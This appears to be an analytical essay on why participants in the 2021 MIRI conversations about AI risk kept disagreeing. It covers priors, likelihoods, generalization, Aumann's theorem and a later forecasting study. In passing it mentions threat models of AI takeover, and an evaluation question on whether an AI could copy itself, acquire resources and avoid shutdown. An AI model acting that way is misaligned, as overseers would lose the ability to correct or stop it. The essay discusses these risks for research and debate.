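If vocabulary were the main problem, an accurate paraphrase should have helped more than it did. On September 8 Soares suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky were misunderstanding each other and asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo's paraphrase was that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks has to search through options in a general, flexible way, so confining the search to a safe region will be very hard. Yudkowsky corrected one phrase, saying that hardly anything is necessary for every possible AI and that he was talking about the designs people are likely to find first. Soares said the summary seemed good and that he now thought the misunderstanding he had suspected had not happened.

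Ngo and Yudkowsky then argued for another hour. Ngo asked what separates an AI that plays chess at human level from one that colonizes galaxies, and they disagreed about nanotechnology, human culture and how much a pivotal act requires. The same thing happened to Shah in November: twenty-one minutes after Soares called his account of MIRI's view "passable", Shah wrote that he was still confused by MIRI's confidence in it.

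These cases are fairly strong evidence that the optimists did not disagree with Yudkowsky simply because they misunderstood him, but they are no evidence about whether he understood them. At the end of the September 8 session, Soares said he would like Yudkowsky to understand Ngo's criticism of his abstractions well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction. In the next session, Yudkowsky said this would be painful to type, and he did not do it.

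Yudkowsky also thought the paraphrases kept going wrong in the same way. On September 10, he complained that Ngo presented whatever Yudkowsky had just discussed as Yudkowsky's key idea. He suggested two explanations, which he called uncharitable: describing someone as obsessed with an odd concept lowers their status, and it lets the listener feel that nothing is left to understand. Ngo said he had emphasized the "outcome pump", an imaginary device that selects futures in which a chosen outcome happens, because it was easy to convey and resembled the time-travel story that had helped Yudkowsky understand optimization. He said he had emphasized consequentialism because it kept coming up.

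### The same evidence with a different meaning

Suppose instead that the participants differed only in their priors. Take the claim that AI will be able to do research beyond human ability before it pursues goals of its own. The numbers here are only illustrative. Ngo starts at 60% and Yudkowsky at 10%, and both think GPT-3, which can reason a little but doesn't seem to want anything, is three times as probable if the claim is true:

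Ngo: odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or 82%

Yudkowsky: odds of 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or 25%

They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. Two more independent observations of the same strength would take Ngo to 98% and Yudkowsky to 75%. If people differ only in their priors, enough evidence will bring their estimates close together.

This is not how they read GPT-3. Ngo took it as a sign that reasoning and goal-seeking can come apart. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 lacked goals because it also lacked the deeper patterns that general intelligence requires, which suggests, if anything, that goals and general intelligence come together. So give them the same starting point and different likelihoods:

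| | Probability of GPT-3 if the claim is true | If it is false | Change in odds | New probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | 60% | 20% | × 3 | 75% |
| Yudkowsky | 40% | 50% | × 0.8 | 44% |

The two began in agreement and now disagree after one observation. After three such observations, Ngo would be at 96% and Yudkowsky at 34%. Their views move further apart with more evidence of this kind, so waiting for better language models would not necessarily have helped them agree.

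Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3 favored Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, because both thought Hanson's view made such a general system improbable. They disagreed only about whether it also favored Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's.

Yudkowsky and Ngo had a similar disagreement about the lessons of the COVID pandemic. Yudkowsky pointed to American regulators, who stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests while the official tests were giving bad results. He concluded that governments respond to a crisis with astonishing incompetence, in some specific way nobody can predict. Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and said that it "isn't sane", and Soares warned him about making personal attacks. Ngo explained that he was not predicting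 such a response, only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation. When Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not realized they were an option.

Differences in priors did matter elsewhere. In November Yudkowsky compared alignment to software projects, new rockets and codes whose inventors never seriously tried to break them. He cited experiments in which people's expected-case estimates were nearly the same as their best-case ones, and the actual results were worse than their worst case. He thought the other participants were living in a "Murphy-free fantasy world", where things don't go wrong just because they can. Shah had described the opposite error, a "Murphy bias", in which people assume the worst will happen unless they have an ironclad argument for safety. He called this an uncharitable reading of Yudkowsky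 and Soares and said he didn't think it was true.

Soares suggested an optimist might respond that many things work out easily and get little attention because they are soon finished. The disagreement is then about how often a difficult new technology works the first time, and which past projects to count when estimating this. Someone who counts rockets will start with a much higher probability of disaster than someone who counts everything engineers have built. But both can agree that a particular failed test is bad news, and on how bad it is, so this part of the disagreement should shrink as tests accumulate.

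### How far a skill spreads

In the GPT-3 case, each man's likelihoods came from his idea of what training puts into a network. The clearest statement of the difference is from September 14, when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why humans can still pursue outcomes in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. Ngo thought this was only because people can reflect on their own goals, or because the two worlds are similar in important ways. Yudkowsky replied, "False". He thought that the brain is large but the pattern that makes its behavior coherent is simple, and that a very simple pattern can generalize across weak similarities.

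A toy example shows why this is hard to settle by looking at trained systems. Suppose that a program learns from three pairs of numbers:

1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6

One program stores the three pairs in a table, and another learns to double its input. They perform equally well on everything in the training set. When the input is 100, the first has no answer and the second gives 200. Success in training is equally probable for both programs, so it can't show which one the training has produced. The participants were guessing how much of an AI's ability, and how much of its good behavior, would turn out to be like the doubling rule:

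| | Ability outside training | Good behavior outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Spreads widely once the patterns are deep enough | Breaks down by default |
| Ngo | Spreads unevenly, and may leave out traits that training never rewarded | Obedience may hold as a rough constraint |
| Shah | Spreads further as shallow rules gradually become deeper | May hold; nobody has shown that it will or won't |

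Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to isolating this difference on September 8, when they discussed whether an AI could design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, using specialized abilities and never learning to think about anything else. Yudkowsky answered "Perhaps, but not by default". Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do without threatening anybody. Yudkowsky said this might be a crux for him. He didn't believe the two tasks posed the same kind of problem, but said that if they did, people might be able to use a successor to AlphaFold to design nanomachines, and it would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

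Shortly before that, Ngo had proposed measuring the danger by how much extra reward a nanomachine designer would get for learning to model humans, compared with getting better at designing nanomachines. If the extra reward is very small, training puts little pressure on the designer to learn about humans. Yudkowsky answered with his example of handaxes and nuclear power plants, and Ngo replied that the example depended on the genomic bottleneck.

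Christiano's argument about evolution resembles Ngo's. Both expect training to improve mainly what it rewards, whereas Yudkowsky expects important abilities to arrive as by-products. This difference affects their views on whether a safe AI can do alignment research, whether chimpanzees are a good precedent for a sudden takeoff, and whether rated emails can teach an AI how to behave when it designs nanomachines. Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected skill at theorem-proving to spread slowly to other tasks, and they agreed that it is a relatively safe task, which supports the view that their disagreements come from different expectations about generalization.

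A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Yudkowsky's belief that abilities are closely linked might explain his view that animals have little moral importance. If a rich inner life comes only with general intelligence, creatures without that intelligence don't have one. The reader thought abilities and feelings were both much more separable. The reader also remarked that Yudkowsky has a theory for almost everything important, while most people are comfortable without one. The reader offered all this tentatively and doubted that they could state Yudkowsky's view correctly.

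### What a shared model would not have settled

Some disputes in the logs, such as the one about what governments would do, would continue even if everyone agreed about generalization. On September 14, Yudkowsky treated the Cold War hot line between Washington and Moscow as roughly the upper limit of what rival governments can manage together. He thought governments would most likely not prepare for AGI at all, just as they had not prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007. He put the probability of this above 50% for any single government, such as the American or British one. Ngo asked whether the upper limit would still apply after the world had gone through a century's worth of change in ten years. Yudkowsky didn't expect the world to reach that stage before AGI killed everyone, so the political dispute depended partly on takeoff.

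This dispute can't account for most of the difference between them. Yudkowsky said that the world would be vastly safer if only two actors could ever build AGI, but that the chance of survival would still not be over 50%. He remained very pessimistic even when he assumed a far better political situation than he expected, so the technical disagreement must matter a great deal.

The economic disputes are also somewhat separate from the question of how models generalize, because people can revise their views about housing permits and vaccine approval without learning anything about what a neural network will do outside its training. Yudkowsky argued that regulation will keep AI out of most of the economy. Shah commented on September 21 that this argument moved him somewhat towards a fast takeoff as Christiano defines it, though he was unsure how much it changed his estimate of catastrophe. Ngo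 agreed that regulation is a huge problem but did not think it nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff.

Different models of generalization therefore explain why the participants disagreed on so many technical questions, and in which direction, but they don't fully explain Yudkowsky's confidence. Shah accepted that alignment might fail to carry over, and could have used much the same model with less certainty about its predictions. On September 14, Soares suggested that there was a "meta-crux" about what conclusions different kinds of observation support. He thought it might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated and Ngo's were not. Yudkowsky and Ngo's dispute over advance predictions was largely about this, but they changed the subject soon afterwards.

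### Homework exercises

Yudkowsky thought Ngo and others were not persuaded because people can't acquire certain very general ideas by hearing them stated. He told Ngo that people need to work through examples until they see the same structure in each. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman, whose students in Brazil had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realize that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky also recalled that as a young child he tried to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and thought that enough cleverness might make the answer 7. He believed that people who propose a powerful planner without consequentialism are making the same kind of mistake.

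Two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, had not been enough for him. He understood the general idea of optimization only when he wrote a story about time travel. In the story, history has to be consistent with the time traveler's journey, and this requirement alone leads to the deaths of the people who built the machine, although no mind planned them. He believed he had an unusual talent for this kind of mathematics, so he expected other people to need more exercises than he did, and he didn't know which ones to give them.

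Some ideas take practice to understand. Many students can recite the definition of a derivative long before they can use it. But it is hard to test whether lack of practice explains the disagreement, because Yudkowsky can say of anyone who remains unconvinced that they haven't done enough exercises. He said that even he didn't have the exercises, so Ngo couldn't do them and see whether they changed his mind. A fair test would use problems whose answers both sides accept in advance. If people who learned to solve them came to share Yudkowsky's fears, that would be good evidence for his explanation, and if they still disagreed, that would be good evidence against it.

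Ngo offered to stop debating and switch to "learning-mode", and asked how Yudkowsky had come to hold the belief. Yudkowsky had already been working with Cotra on a way to convey why deep patterns generalize. He said the work had shown him how much there was to explain and had made him reluctant to go through it again in a chat. Ngo asked when the work would be public and whether a rough outline might help in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought an outline could be useful but didn't want to attempt it that day. So the participants spent many hours debating the consequences of an idea that Yudkowsky did not think he could explain in that format.

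### Updates that people can see coming

Yudkowsky also argued that Ngo should move towards him even before understanding the details. If ignorance makes abilities look more separate than they are, learning the truth should predictably make them look more connected, so Ngo could adjust his estimate immediately.

The argument relies on a real property of probability. Someone's probability now has to equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If reading a book has a 50% chance of raising your estimate to 70% and a 50% chance of lowering it to 30%, then:

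0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

So you should be at 50% before you open the book. If you think you're equally likely to end up at 60% or 70%, you should already be at 65%. A perfect reasoner can't expect something they haven't read yet to persuade them in a particular direction.

But this helps only if one knows the direction of the error, and Yudkowsky had accepted Ngo's point that ignorance can also make people treat separate abilities as one. If the two errors are equally likely and equally large, Ngo should keep his estimate. To establish a direction, Yudkowsky would have needed evidence about which mistake people in Ngo's position usually make, such as past cases where outsiders guessed how closely two abilities were connected and experts later found out.

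At the end of the September 14 session, Ngo did what Yudkowsky was complaining about. He wrote that he had hardly changed his mind, plausibly because he hadn't yet absorbed Yudkowsky's views. He expected to move toward those views after thinking them over, though probably not most of the way. Under the strict rule above, he should have immediately shifted as far as he expected to. But real people have to work through an argument before they know what it implies, so his caution was sensible. He became more worried over the next few weeks, so his prediction was fairly good.

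Yudkowsky applied the same rule to the whole field when he talked to Shah. He said that young researchers start out hopeful and become pessimistic after their first ideas fail, and that since they can see this coming, they should be pessimistic already. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. Yudkowsky replied that in this field researchers learn that lesson when a superintelligence kills everyone, and Shah withdrew the offer because nobody could collect. But many smaller ideas would fail or succeed long before that, and a survey could have tracked how researchers responded. Yudkowsky and Shah dropped the subject in about two minutes, although it was one of the few disagreements in the logs about something observable within a few years.

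### What the format left out

On September 14 Ngo said he thought the chat format had reached diminishing returns. Yudkowsky blamed the time they had spent on abstractions and on how to argue, and suggested that somebody take on the thankless job of stopping such digressions. Ngo was less sure, because the argument relied heavily on some of the abstractions. After the session, Yudkowsky was surprised at how badly he had followed his own advice and asked Soares to interrupt next time.

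The plan to publish also limited what they said. Ngo mostly avoided politics on September 8, partly because he felt less expert in it and partly because his remarks would be public. Soares was happy to cut sensitive passages if that would help them agree. Yudkowsky preferred to avoid discussions they would have to delete, because the cuts would make the rest harder to follow. In November he noticed another problem. The conversation with Shah had begun to create a backlog of unanswered messages instead of taking up fixed hours, and he gave up on replying to all of them.

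The format slowed the debate and left gaps in it. But it probably isn't why the disagreement persisted, because Christiano and Yudkowsky were just as far apart when they exchanged carefully written essays in 2022.

### Aumann's theorem

According to a famous theorem, honest, rational people should not keep disagreeing like this. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proves that if two people have the same prior and receive different private information, and their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

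Suppose Ana and Ben know that an urn's balls are either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, with equal probability. Each privately draws one ball and puts it back.

1. Ana draws red. She announces a probability of 2/3 that the urn is mostly red.
2. Ben has drawn blue, so on his own he would say 1/3. Ana's number tells him that she drew red. The two draws cancel out, and he announces 1/2.
3. If Ben had drawn red, he would have announced 4/5. Ana concludes that he drew blue, and she moves to 1/2 too.

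They now agree, although neither has told the other what they drew. Each treated the other's opinion as evidence.

Several of the theorem's conditions failed in the MIRI conversations. For one, the participants did not exchange probability estimates. Yudkowsky would say only that the chance of a miracle saving the world was below 10%. He told Ngo that he didn't find numbers especially helpful there, and that he suspected he would not publish one if he had it. Ngo described his own view only as a broad range of possibilities.

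They also didn't trust each other's reasoning enough to learn much from each other's confidence. Ben can learn from Ana's announcement only because he is sure that she can tell red from blue and calculates correctly. Yudkowsky thought that most people in the effective altruism movement, which includes many AI safety researchers, were bad at explicit reasoning about evidence. He expected to have more luck correcting their specific errors than getting them out of an "infinite pit of humble ignorance". Ngo thought that Yudkowsky was ignoring a large warning sign by relying on a theory without advance predictions.

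The condition of a common prior is also stricter than it sounds, because Aumann's prior covers everything that might happen, including what each person might observe. It therefore includes how probable GPT-3 is if reasoning and goals can be separated, and how probable it is if they can't. Ana and Ben agree about the urn only because they agree on how many red balls each kind of urn contains. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, so in Aumann's terms they had different priors even if they had started out equally worried. Distinguishing priors from likelihoods is still useful in practice, because people can examine a disputed likelihood by asking what kind of training would produce which behavior.

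### A better-organized attempt

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran an experiment that removed many of the practical obstacles. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics worked together for about two months. The worried participants were experts on AI or its risks, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They discussed each other's arguments, gave probabilities, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

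At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved substantially towards the other. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, a difference of roughly 200 times. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer to one of these questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. If each further answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take about 14 answers to halve it.

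The researchers found little evidence that the participants had failed to engage with or understand each other. Different expectations for the years before 2030 did not explain much of the disagreement either. The researchers thought that differences in long-term expectations and broader worldview mattered more. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

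This makes the format a less plausible explanation for the failure to agree in 2021, since people who used a better format, with numbers and a systematic search for cruxes, did not converge either. It also supports Soares's suggestion that people disagree about how much confidence a chain of reasoning can justify. But the comparison is loose. Ngo, Shah and Christiano all took theoretical arguments about AI seriously enough to build careers on them, and none of them put the probability near 0.12%. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky depended more on particular claims about what training does, which researchers can investigate with experiments. A skeptic who distrusts the whole style of argument has less reason to care about the results of those experiments.
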